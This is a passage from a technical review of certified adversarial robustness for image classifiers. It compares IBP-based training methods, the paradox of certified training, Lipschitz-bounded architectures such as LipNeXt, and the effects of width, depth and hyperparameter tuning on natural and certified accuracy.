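| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

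A tightness of 0.001 means that the IBP box is a thousand times as wide as the best possible one, so IBP has practically no chance of certifying the PGD network. Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii, as expected given that exact IBP bounds constrain the signs of the weights. Certified accuracy is higher for networks with low tightness at 2/255, but higher for those with high tightness at 8/255.

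Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in their own networks. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose consistently as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii the two had no clear relationship, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

A network with low tightness can still be certifiable because the final verifier is much more precise than IBP. The verifier slows down as the number of unstable neurons grows. A neuron is unstable if its ReLU can be either active or inactive within the ball. According to Mao, Müller and colleagues, only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii researchers usually study.

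Mao and colleagues estimated this share by running the network on 50 randomly perturbed copies of each picture and counting the neurons that switched. This method can miss some unstable neurons, but for the certified networks the counts came very close to upper limits from IBP. On MNIST, adversarial training gave a much smaller share than standard training, and certified training reduced it further. At ε = 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as the EDAC network. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so a picture with 20 unstable neurons, for example, would have up to about a million cases, while one with 60 would have up to about 10¹⁸.

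IBP training gets some of its precision by switching neurons off. A neuron that is inactive throughout the ball outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the width of the next box, but it also contributes nothing to the classification. Inactive neurons alone can't explain IBP's loss of accuracy, although researchers had blamed them for it. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and still had better natural and certified accuracy.

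The tightness a method produces depends mainly on the size of the box it propagates in training. Mao, Müller and colleagues varied ε and SABR's λ on a three-layer network and found that tightness followed the product λε much more closely than ε alone. Training with a small box can therefore prepare a network for a large radius without forcing its tightness close to 1.

But the weight on IBP can also be too low. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested a method that combines the IBP loss with an attack-based loss, varying the IBP share α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet. Natural and adversarial accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. Past that point, the network may be getting more robust while the verifier can prove less. The CNN7 results at 2/255 show a mild form of this. The gap between adversarial and certified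 accuracy is 0.11 points for IBP and 3.28 points for MTL-IBP, although MTL-IBP is well ahead on both measures.

### The paradox of certified training

More precise bounding methods often train worse networks than IBP does, even though IBP's loose bounds greatly reduce accuracy. This result is known as the paradox of certified training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five bounding methods, or relaxations: IBP, CROWN, CROWN-IBP, hBox (which is exact except at unstable neurons) and DeepZ (which encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines).

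They first measured the precision of each relaxation on one normally trained MNIST network, using the area under the curve of certified images against radius. This precision is a property of the bounding method, unlike propagation tightness, which is a property of a network. They then trained a small convolutional network with each relaxation and certified each network at ε = 0.3.

| Relaxation | Precision | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? |
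|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

The problem must lie in the search for good weights. Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter one has at least as high a certified accuracy, because the tighter relaxation can certify everything the looser one can. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so suitable weights existed, but training did not find them.

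Their explanation is based on continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make its limits jump. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and one trainable weight w, and its output is ReLU(x + w) + 1. For every w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and IBP gives exactly that. CROWN replaces the lower edge of an unstable ReLU with a straight line, which is either zero or the neuron's sum, whichever fits better. When w is zero or negative, it uses zero, and the lower limit on the output is 1. When w is slightly above zero, it uses the sum x + w, and the limit is w. Raising w from 0 to 0.01 therefore lowers the limit from 1 to 0.01, although the network hardly changes. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope at w = 0.01 doesn't reflect the much better limit at w = 0.

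Sensitivity describes how complicated the limits are as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move along a straight line, IBP's limits change linearly, apart from kinks at the ReLUs. DeepZ and CROWN enclose each ReLU between lines whose slopes are ratios of earlier limits, so every further layer makes the formula more complicated. For three linear layers of 100 neurons with ReLUs in between, the limits can be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. The actual degree may be far lower, but such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

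The table alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because the relaxations differ in several ways. A separate experiment isolates continuity better. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. They also built versions that widened the intervals by smaller, varying amounts, which made the bounds tighter but caused them to jump as the weights changed. At one setting, the continuous version reached a certified accuracy of 77.3% on MNIST. A tighter version with few jumps reached 79.6%, but one with a thousand times as many jumps reached only 11.3%, about the level of a network that gives the same answer for every picture. Training evidently still works with some discontinuity, but not much. The researchers tried to repair the existing relaxations too, but improving one property often made another worse, and none of the repaired versions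 beat IBP.

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) smoothed the loss without changing the relaxations. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many slightly different weights, which turns jumps into slopes and can remove shallow local optima. They certified every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier to keep the comparison fair.

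On a three-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary training gave a certified accuracy of 37.69% with IBP and 36.72% with CROWN. With smoothing, CROWN rose to 38.95% and IBP fell to 34.09%, so CROWN overtook IBP, as the explanation predicts. At 8/255, however, CROWN with smoothing reached only 22.19%, compared with 25.72% for ordinary IBP training.

A version of smoothing that takes less compute, averaging the gradients at only two perturbed sets of weights, worked on five-layer networks. On the wider five-layer network, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.34%, against 56.36% for MTL-IBP. That is about five points below what MTL-IBP reaches on CNN7, where computing CROWN bounds during training still takes too much compute. Smoothing therefore partly solves the paradox on small networks and at small radii, but someone training CNN7 still has to use IBP-based methods.

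### Learning from a PGD-trained network

Another way to narrow the accuracy gap is to use a PGD-trained network as a teacher for a certifiable one. De Palma's 2026 method, CC-Dist, does this with the same architecture for both networks. It adds a term to a combined attack-and-IBP loss that penalizes differences between the values entering the student's last layer and those entering the teacher's. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding this term raised average natural accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by about one point, and the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs.

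AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains a student network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as a teacher network gives on clean ones, and adds an IBP loss. It reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. Mao and colleagues reported 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP.

The attacked pictures are essential for transferring the teacher's robustness to the student. The same paper reports a test without any IBP loss, in which a student learned to match a PGD-trained teacher of the same architecture on clean pictures only. At 2/255, the student's natural accuracy was slightly higher than the teacher's (89.89% against 88.67%), but its adversarial accuracy was much lower (30.72% against 72.41%). At 8/255, the two networks had similar natural accuracy, but the student's adversarial accuracy was 0.52%, against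 42.48% for the teacher.

Even with distillation, making a network certifiable greatly reduces its natural accuracy at the larger radius, 8/255. De Palma's student network had a natural accuracy of 55.13% at that radius, compared with 78.16% for its teacher.

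## Choosing the architecture and its size

CNN7, the network used for most of the results above, has only seven layers, while many ordinary image classifiers have dozens. Adding layers loosens IBP's bounds very quickly, while adding neurons to each layer loosens them slowly. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this problem because their layers cannot amplify a change in their input, and researchers have built Lipschitz-bounded networks much larger than CNN7.

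### Width and depth before training

Training starts from random weights, so a random network shows how loose the bounds are at the outset. Mao, Müller and colleagues calculated its propagation tightness, the width of the best possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box. For two linear layers with d neurons between them and weights drawn from a bell curve around zero, the ratio of the average widths is

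τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The formula follows from how random signs cancel. Each input reaches each output along d paths, one through each hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of two random weights. IBP adds the absolute values of these products, which gives 2d/π on average if the weights have a standard deviation of 1. In the true output, the products keep their random signs and largely cancel, as in a random walk, where d steps lead only about √d steps from the start. The absolute value of their sum averages about √(2d/π), and dividing this by IBP's 2d/π gives √(π/(2d)).

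Tightness is therefore 0.79 for two hidden neurons, 0.125 for 100 and 0.056 for 500, roughly the size of CNN7's last hidden layer. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the tightness.

Depth does more damage because the losses multiply. Mao, Müller and colleagues grouped the layers into pairs and showed that each pair costs at least the factor for two layers. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d neurons,

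τ ≤ τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋

where ⌊L/2⌋ is the number of complete pairs. With 500 neurons per layer, the limit is 0.056 for two layers, about 0.0002 for six and less than one in a million for ten. Two more layers of this width lower the limit by a factor of 18.

Smaller starting weights don't help, because their size cancels out of the ratio. A popular starting scheme for certified training keeps the IBP boxes about equally wide from layer to layer, but doesn't make them tighter. ReLUs help a little, raising tightness by a factor of about √2, because about half of the neurons are inactive at the start, which halves the number of paths. In random versions of CNN7 with ReLUs, tightness still fell exponentially with depth and much more slowly with width.

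### Width and depth after training

IBP training raises tightness by restricting the signs of the weights, which reduces accuracy. A deeper network starts with looser bounds, so training has to restrict it more. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of the training pictures that IBP could certify. The share rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network can represent more functions and so should fit its training pictures at least as well as a shallower one. Tightness fell up to seven layers and rose after that.

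The researchers conclude that the deeper networks fit worse because training had to restrict them more. The pattern is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since deep networks can be hard to train for other reasons.

By contrast, increasing CNN7's width from half to 16 times the standard raised the share of certified training images at every step, with diminishing returns, while tightness fell gradually.

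A trained network also needs width because a narrow layer can't preserve a box. It can in principle keep everything that distinguishes one picture from another, though, since pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Mao, Müller and colleagues analysed a layer that compresses d numbers into k, followed by one that expands them back to d. If the pictures lie in a suitable k-dimensional space, the two layers can return them unchanged. For a randomly oriented space and large d, however, IBP multiplies the radius of the box by about 0.64k. With k = 50, the radius grows 32-fold, and even the tightest possible box grows five- to sixfold. A layer as wide as the input can copy every number, which leaves the box unchanged.

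These results led the researchers to train wider versions of CNN7 and certify them on test pictures with a complete verifier. Doubling the width had the following effects, in per cent:

| Dataset and radius | Training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
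| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33 → 25.40 | 19.46 → 19.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63 → 28.97 | 21.21 → 21.36 |

Quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy on MNIST by 0.09 to 0.47 points in four comparisons. With IBP at 8/255, certified accuracy fell by 0.19 points, although Mao, Müller and colleagues write that width helped in all settings. Most of these changes are no larger than the differences expected between repeated runs, so a single comparison means little. The rise in certified accuracy in ten of the eleven comparisons is more convincing.

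For the standard CNN7, the training algorithm matters more than the width. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, switching from IBP to SABR adds 7 points of certified accuracy, while doubling the width adds at most 1.16 points. A network that is too small can gain much more from width. When a fully connected network with six hidden layers was trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy rose from 67.71% with 100 neurons per layer to 73.77% with 200 and 79.89% with 400.

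### Layers that cannot amplify a change

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by √2. The architecture has to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 while still letting training produce large margins.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. In the small network C from the hand calculation, both hidden neurons have the weights (1, 2). The input change (1, 2) has a length of √5 and changes both neurons' sums by 5, so the output change has a length of 5√2. The layer therefore stretches this change by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, and no other direction gives a larger factor. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each could have a combined constant of up to about 58.

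Dividing all the weights by the largest singular value brings a layer's constant down to 1. For network C, this changes the weights to about (0.32, 0.63). The rescaled layer keeps the full length of a change along (1, 2) but still removes any change along (2, −1). In a deep network, such losses accumulate and shrink the differences between pictures of different classes, which makes large margins harder to reach.

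Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of any change in their input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes them as fundamental to 1-Lipschitz networks, because multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants then gives a tight bound for the whole network.

Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is the difficult part, since an ordinary training step changes every weight separately. Brau and colleagues describe three solutions:

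- **A penalty in the loss.** Training adds a term that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but they don't reach it exactly, so the strict bound is lost.
- **A formula inside the layer.** Training adjusts a matrix θ freely, and a fixed formula turns it into suitable weights. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, it always yields a rotation, and θ only determines the angle. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz for every θ, but the computer has to evaluate the formula and its derivatives at every training step.
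- **A different optimiser.** The weights start out orthogonal, and every training step moves them to another orthogonal matrix.

Most published designs use a formula, and some formulas rescale the weights instead of making them orthogonal. One, called AOL, divides each column of θ by a number large enough to guarantee a constant of at most 1. According to Hu and colleagues, AOL layers and two related designs may start far from orthogonal but are nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

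### Scaling to two billion parameters

Until recently, most Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues built versions of LipNeXt with one and two billion parameters by reducing the computation needed to maintain orthogonality and by removing convolutions.

LipNeXt relies on the optimiser to keep its matrices orthogonal. At each step, the optimiser multiplies the current matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix whose transpose is −A. Computing a matrix exponential exactly takes too long for a large network. But large networks also need small training steps, so A is small and the first terms of the series

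exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

are usually enough. For a rotation by 0.01 radians, stopping after A²/2 changes lengths by about one part in a billion. These errors build up over many steps, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The approximation adds at most five matrix multiplications to an update.

Convolutions need a separate solution. A convolution computes each new pixel from a small neighbourhood of old ones, using the same weights everywhere. Earlier 1-Lipschitz designs often handled them by converting the picture into frequencies and back, which requires complex numbers and a lot of memory. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture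 and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and leaves the others in place, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. Over many blocks, information can travel across the whole picture.

The resulting network consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications and shifts, and trains stably with 16-bit numbers. LiResNet, an earlier design, sometimes produced numbers too large for that format and needed 32 bits. On one machine with eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a frequency-based design with 86 million.

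The following ImageNet results are in per cent, with radii in the ℓ2 norm. "Extra images" means that training also used artificially generated pictures.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Natural, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 1 | Natural, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8 | 14.2 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | – | – | 49.3 | 37.6 |
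| BRONet | 86 million | yes | – | – | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.2 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

At ε = 1, the larger LipNeXt has 8.2 points more certified accuracy than LiResNet and more than twice its natural accuracy. At the smaller radius, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of the BRONet with extra images, although LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters.

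Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. Their two networks with two billion parameters share an architecture, but natural accuracy is 41.0% for the one trained for the larger radius and 57.0% for the other. The first is less accurate because it had to produce larger margins.

Width also helps LipNeXt more than depth does. On 400 of the ImageNet classes at ε = 1, a network with 32 layers and a width of 2,048 reached a certified accuracy of 26.2%. Doubling the width or quadrupling the depth quadruples the number of parameters, but the wider network reached 30.0% and the deeper one only 26.8%. In a second comparison, Hu and colleagues give 28.9% for a network with the same depth and width as the deeper one, which is still below the wider network. The two-point difference between the deeper network's results is a reason not to trust small gaps, such as the 0.4 points between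 the best network with a billion parameters, which has 32 layers, and one with 64.

More parameters don't always improve the bounds on a small dataset. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, doubling LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised natural accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%. But at 108/255, certified accuracy fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting. With generated training images, further widening raised certified accuracy at all three radii they tested.

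Hu and colleagues adapted LipNeXt's overall layout from LiResNet and took some design ideas from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They left out attention, the central component of transformers. An attention layer uses its input to compute a weight for each part of that input, then applies those weights to the same input. This in effect multiplies the input by itself, so the slope has no upper limit, as with the function x², and attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Researchers have designed replacements that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

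Text also needs a different measure of distance, because a word can't be changed by a small fraction such as 2/255, as a pixel value can. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method for text classifiers that counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. A certificate then guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for up to a certain number of edits. The method depends on a known constant for every layer, so making a language model larger does not by itself provide such a certificate.

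### Whether a ranking carries over

An architecture that does well with one training method may do worse with another. Width is an example. Mao, Müller and colleagues contrast their results with a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues on robustness to attacks. In that study, wider networks had higher natural accuracy, but their answers changed more easily under perturbation. Accuracy under attack requires an answer that is both correct and stable, so widening a network can raise or lower it.

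Even within certified training, the widest network isn't always the best choice. Kaulen and colleagues tuned five architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255: CNN5, CNN9 and narrow, standard and wide versions of CNN7. For each training method, they collected the networks that no other network beat on both natural and certified accuracy. The wide CNN7 did very well across methods. But standard CNN7s made up more than half of the networks collected for SABR, and were especially common among those with high certified accuracy. The networks collected for MTL-IBP included three standard CNN7s and one CNN5.

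Kaulen and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. They gave the verifier only 300 seconds per picture, compared with 1,000 in their main experiments, and a short time limit may favour smaller networks. Some of the wide networks may therefore be as robust as the smaller ones but harder to certify, which would still matter to anyone who has to certify a network with limited computing time.

The choice of architecture can also change which training method works best. De Palma, Durand and colleagues compared MTL-IBP, which adds a weighted attack loss and a weighted IBP loss, with Exp-IBP, which multiplies them:

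Exp-IBP loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α

Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP lead to about the same certified accuracy on shallow networks such as CNN7 with the usual long training schedules. But when PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts between layers, was trained with a short schedule on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP could certify almost 20% of the validation images after Exp-IBP training and practically none after MTL-IBP training.

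Depth explains much of this difference. At the start of training, the IBP loss of PreActResNet18 was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks. Suppose the attack loss is 1 and the IBP loss is 10¹⁰. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is about a billion, and the attack loss has practically no influence on it. Lowering α to 10⁻¹⁰ balances the two parts at first, but once the IBP loss has fallen to 100,000, it contributes only 0.00001, too little to drive much further reduction. The Exp-IBP loss with α = 0.1 is 10 at the start and 3.2 when the IBP loss reaches 100,000, so it stays manageable and still falls noticeably as the bounds tighten.

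The same study measured resistance to attacks on CIFAR-10 at the very large radius of 24/255. Training against a one-step attack with added noise led to catastrophic overfitting on PreActResNet18 and CNN7, but not on CNN5. Adding an IBP term through Exp-IBP prevented the overfitting on both larger networks and beat five-step PGD training on all three architectures, but it matched ten-step PGD only on CNN5. On CIFAR-100, PGD training outperformed Exp-IBP on every architecture, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another either.

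Among Lipschitz-bounded networks, the design of the layers seems to matter less than older comparisons suggest. Hu and colleagues list certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 for several designs, first from earlier work without extra images and then from a later comparison with them:

| Layer design | Earlier result | Parameters | Result with extra images | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
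| Cayley | 32.1% | 21 million | 54.3% | 68 million |
| SOC | 36.0% | 27 million | 54.1% | 83 million |
| LOT | 36.3% | 18 million | 52.2% | 59 million |
| BRO | 42.5% | 68 million | 54.5% | 68 million |
| SLL | 47.1% | 236 million | 53.3% | 83 million |

SLL is 15 points ahead of Cayley in the earlier results but one point behind in the later ones, where all five designs lie within 2.3 points of each other. The designs still differ in how they keep the constant at 1. Cayley and LOT use different formulas for orthogonal matrices, while SLL rescales its weights and builds the activation function into the layer. Since SLL layers also become nearly orthogonal during training, the trained networks may be more alike than their formulas are.

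The table doesn't isolate the effect of the extra images, because most of the networks also changed size and may have been trained with a different loss. The loss alone can raise accuracy at one radius relative to another. Brau and colleagues explain that some losses for 1-Lipschitz networks have a temperature setting, and that increasing it raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers natural accuracy. This setting first appeared together with AOL layers. Without extra images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy of all the designs at 108/255 (49.0%), but it is almost six points behind LiResNet at 36/255. Its lead at the larger radius may therefore come from the loss rather than the layers.

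## Tuning the hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses before training, such as the weight of the IBP term in MTL-IBP or the number of passes through the training data. These settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with SABR on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 and reached 30.58% natural accuracy and 20.96% certified accuracy. With the same architecture and method but different settings, Kaulen and colleagues reached 42.10% and 27.42%.

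### What the main settings do to the weights

Several settings control how strongly training tightens the IBP bounds. In IBP training, one of them is κ, the weight of the standard loss on the unperturbed picture:

loss = κ × standard loss + (1 − κ) × IBP loss

The small networks A and B from the hand calculation show the effect of κ. Their standard losses are equal, but A's IBP loss is 0.29 higher because of its opposing weights. With κ = 0.9, the combined losses differ by only 0.03, so a high κ penalizes opposing weights only slightly.

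Lowering SABR's λ, which sets the size of the box for IBP, or MTL-IBP's α, the coefficient of the IBP loss, makes training restrict the network's weights less. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, varied α on CIFAR-10. The best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, but around 0.5 at 8/255. Branch-and-bound is less effective at the larger radius, so training has to tighten the bounds more.

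Developers still have to find α by trial, because the best α is not necessarily the one whose loss comes closest to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this on held-out images, using 15 seconds of branch-and-bound per wrong class to estimate the worst-case loss. The networks with the best results had a training loss above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

Developers can also train at a larger radius than they test at, which pushes the decision boundary further from the training images. Mao and colleagues got their best SABR network for CIFAR-10, tested at 2/255, by training at 3/255. For MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues increased only the attack's radius, to 4.2/255, and left the IBP box at 2/255. This raises the attack loss relative to the IBP loss, much as a lower α would.

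Certified training usually begins with a warm-up, which lowers only the standard loss, and a ramp-up, which raises ε from zero to its final value. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the need for a long ramp-up partly to the starting weights. With a common random initialization, the average width of the IBP box grows by a factor of ¼√n at a layer with n inputs per neuron. CNN7's first fully connected layer has n = 32,768, which gives a factor of 45. The factors for CNN7's first six layers multiply to more than 100,000, without accounting for batch norm.

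Bounds this wide make training unstable at the full ε. One earlier schedule for CIFAR-10 used 900 of its 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) for warm-up and ramp-up. Shi and colleagues drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which keeps the average width of the bounds constant from layer to layer. During the ramp-up, they also penalised growing boxes and layers with too many inactive neurons. With these changes and batch norm in every layer, they reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% at ε = 8/255 after 160 epochs.

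L1 regularisation adds the sum of the absolute weights, times a small coefficient, to the loss. This pushes weights towards zero, and those that contribute little reach it first. The absolute hidden weights add up to 4 in network A and 2 in network B, so L1 regularisation favours B, as IBP does. Mao and colleagues used L1 regularisation because networks trained with published settings often did much better on their training pictures than on new ones. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a coefficient of 0.000001 raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, but 0.000005 lowered it to 54.11%. At 8/255, even the smaller coefficient lowered certified accuracy by 0.92 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the half-point gain could be due to chance.

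### Batch norm

Batch norm subtracts the mean of the values entering a ReLU, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a trainable scale and shift. Shi and colleagues found that this helps IBP training because it centres the intervals near zero, so fewer neurons become permanently inactive.

During training, the mean and standard deviation usually come from the current batch of pictures. The finished network uses stored values, which are constants like its weights. Two developers who compute these constants differently will certify different networks, even if their weights are identical.

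Mao and colleagues found two problems in earlier code. Some programs split batches that were too large for memory and computed the mean and standard deviation separately for each part. Some also ran the attack with stored values but computed the standard loss with the current batch's values, so the attack and the loss used slightly different networks in the same training step. Mao and colleagues instead compute the mean and standard deviation once, from the whole unperturbed batch, and use them for the attack and all the losses.

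This correction also made it possible to add the standard loss to the robust loss. At small radii, weighting the standard loss by up to 0.3 could considerably raise both natural and certified accuracy.

Researchers still do not agree on how to compute the constants. De Palma and colleagues use adversarial images during training, while Shi and colleagues use clean ones. Kaulen and colleagues say it is unclear whether this choice makes a decisive difference.

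### Older methods after retuning

When Mao and colleagues retuned the older methods with the corrected code, much of the newer methods' lead disappeared. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracies were 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best recent methods. After retuning, IBP reached 93.80% and the best method, TAPS, reached 93.95%. Mao and colleagues express the lead by dividing IBP's certified error, which is 100% minus its certified accuracy, by the other method's error:

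before: 6.90 / 6.38 − 1 = 8.15%

after: 6.20 / 6.05 − 1 = 2.48%

They call these figures error reductions, but an error reduction is normally given as a share of the original error. As shares of IBP's error, the reductions are 7.54% and 2.42%. On the 10,000 test pictures, the lead shrank from 52 to 15.

Kaulen and colleagues later tuned IBP further and reached a certified accuracy of 94.00%. The MTL-IBP and SABR networks they list for comparison have certified accuracies of 93.73% and at most 93.55%, respectively. On this benchmark, the published advantage of those two methods over IBP therefore came mostly from differences in tuning.

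With the published settings, IBP reached 93.18% in Mao and colleagues' corrected code, only 0.08 points above the published result, and tuning added another 0.62 points. But they point out that the effects of the corrections and the tuning can't be fully separated, because the corrected batch norm allows settings that did not work before.

The code and settings together can reverse the ranking of two training methods. Mao and colleagues trained the smaller CNN5 on MNIST with their own code and with that of De Palma and colleagues, using settings tuned for CNN7. With their own code, IBP had a certified accuracy of 92.88% and MTL-IBP had 92.49%. With the other code, IBP had 81.81% and MTL-IBP had 91.45%, almost ten points more.

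Adversarial training also depends on such details. De Palma (2026) and Mao and colleagues both tested their PGD-trained CNN7 networks with AutoAttack, so the gap of almost six points between their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 must come from the training.

### Searching for the best trade-offs

A single pair of accuracies can hide what a method is capable of. Suppose that someone trains three networks:

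| Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 60% |
| Q | 75% | 63% |
| R | 74% | 61% |

Q beats R on both measures, so there is no reason to choose R. P has higher natural accuracy and Q has higher certified accuracy, so the choice between them depends on what the user needs. P and Q form the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network matches or beats on both measures. Suppose one paper reports only P for its method and a later paper reports only Q for another. The older method might also have reached Q with other settings, so the three-point gain in certified accuracy may not be due to the newer method.

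Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for a whole front for each of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For every method and benchmark, they ran three separate searches of 100 trials, training one network per trial. A statistical model used the results so far to predict natural and certified accuracy for untried settings, and the search continued with those expected to improve the front most. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they confined the search to networks with at least 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy.

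Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search used quick bound propagation, and only a selection of networks from the resulting front was completely verified with α,β-CROWN. Quick verification can give very misleading results. In Mao and colleagues' results at 2/255, quick verification with CROWN-IBP proved robustness on 54.86% of images for the network trained with CROWN-IBP, but on only 23.31% for the network trained with MTL-IBP. Complete verification put the MTL-IBP network more than seven percentage points ahead.

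Kaulen and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how closely the two kinds of verification agreed on the order of the networks in each front, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For MTL-IBP, the correlation was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, so the search may have missed some of the best MTL-IBP networks at the smaller radius.

The table compares Mao and colleagues' results for CNN7 with networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts, in per cent:

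| Dataset and radius | Training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 → 69.18 | 55.99 → 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 → 76.33 | 57.11 → 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 → 80.15 | 63.61 → 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 → 79.87 | 64.41 → 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 → 50.98 | 35.28 → 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 → 52.47 | 32.59 → 34.41 |
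| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 → 56.06 | 35.34 → 34.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 → 54.18 | 35.41 → 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 → 32.12 | 19.82 → 21.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 → 30.82 | 22.14 → 22.20 |
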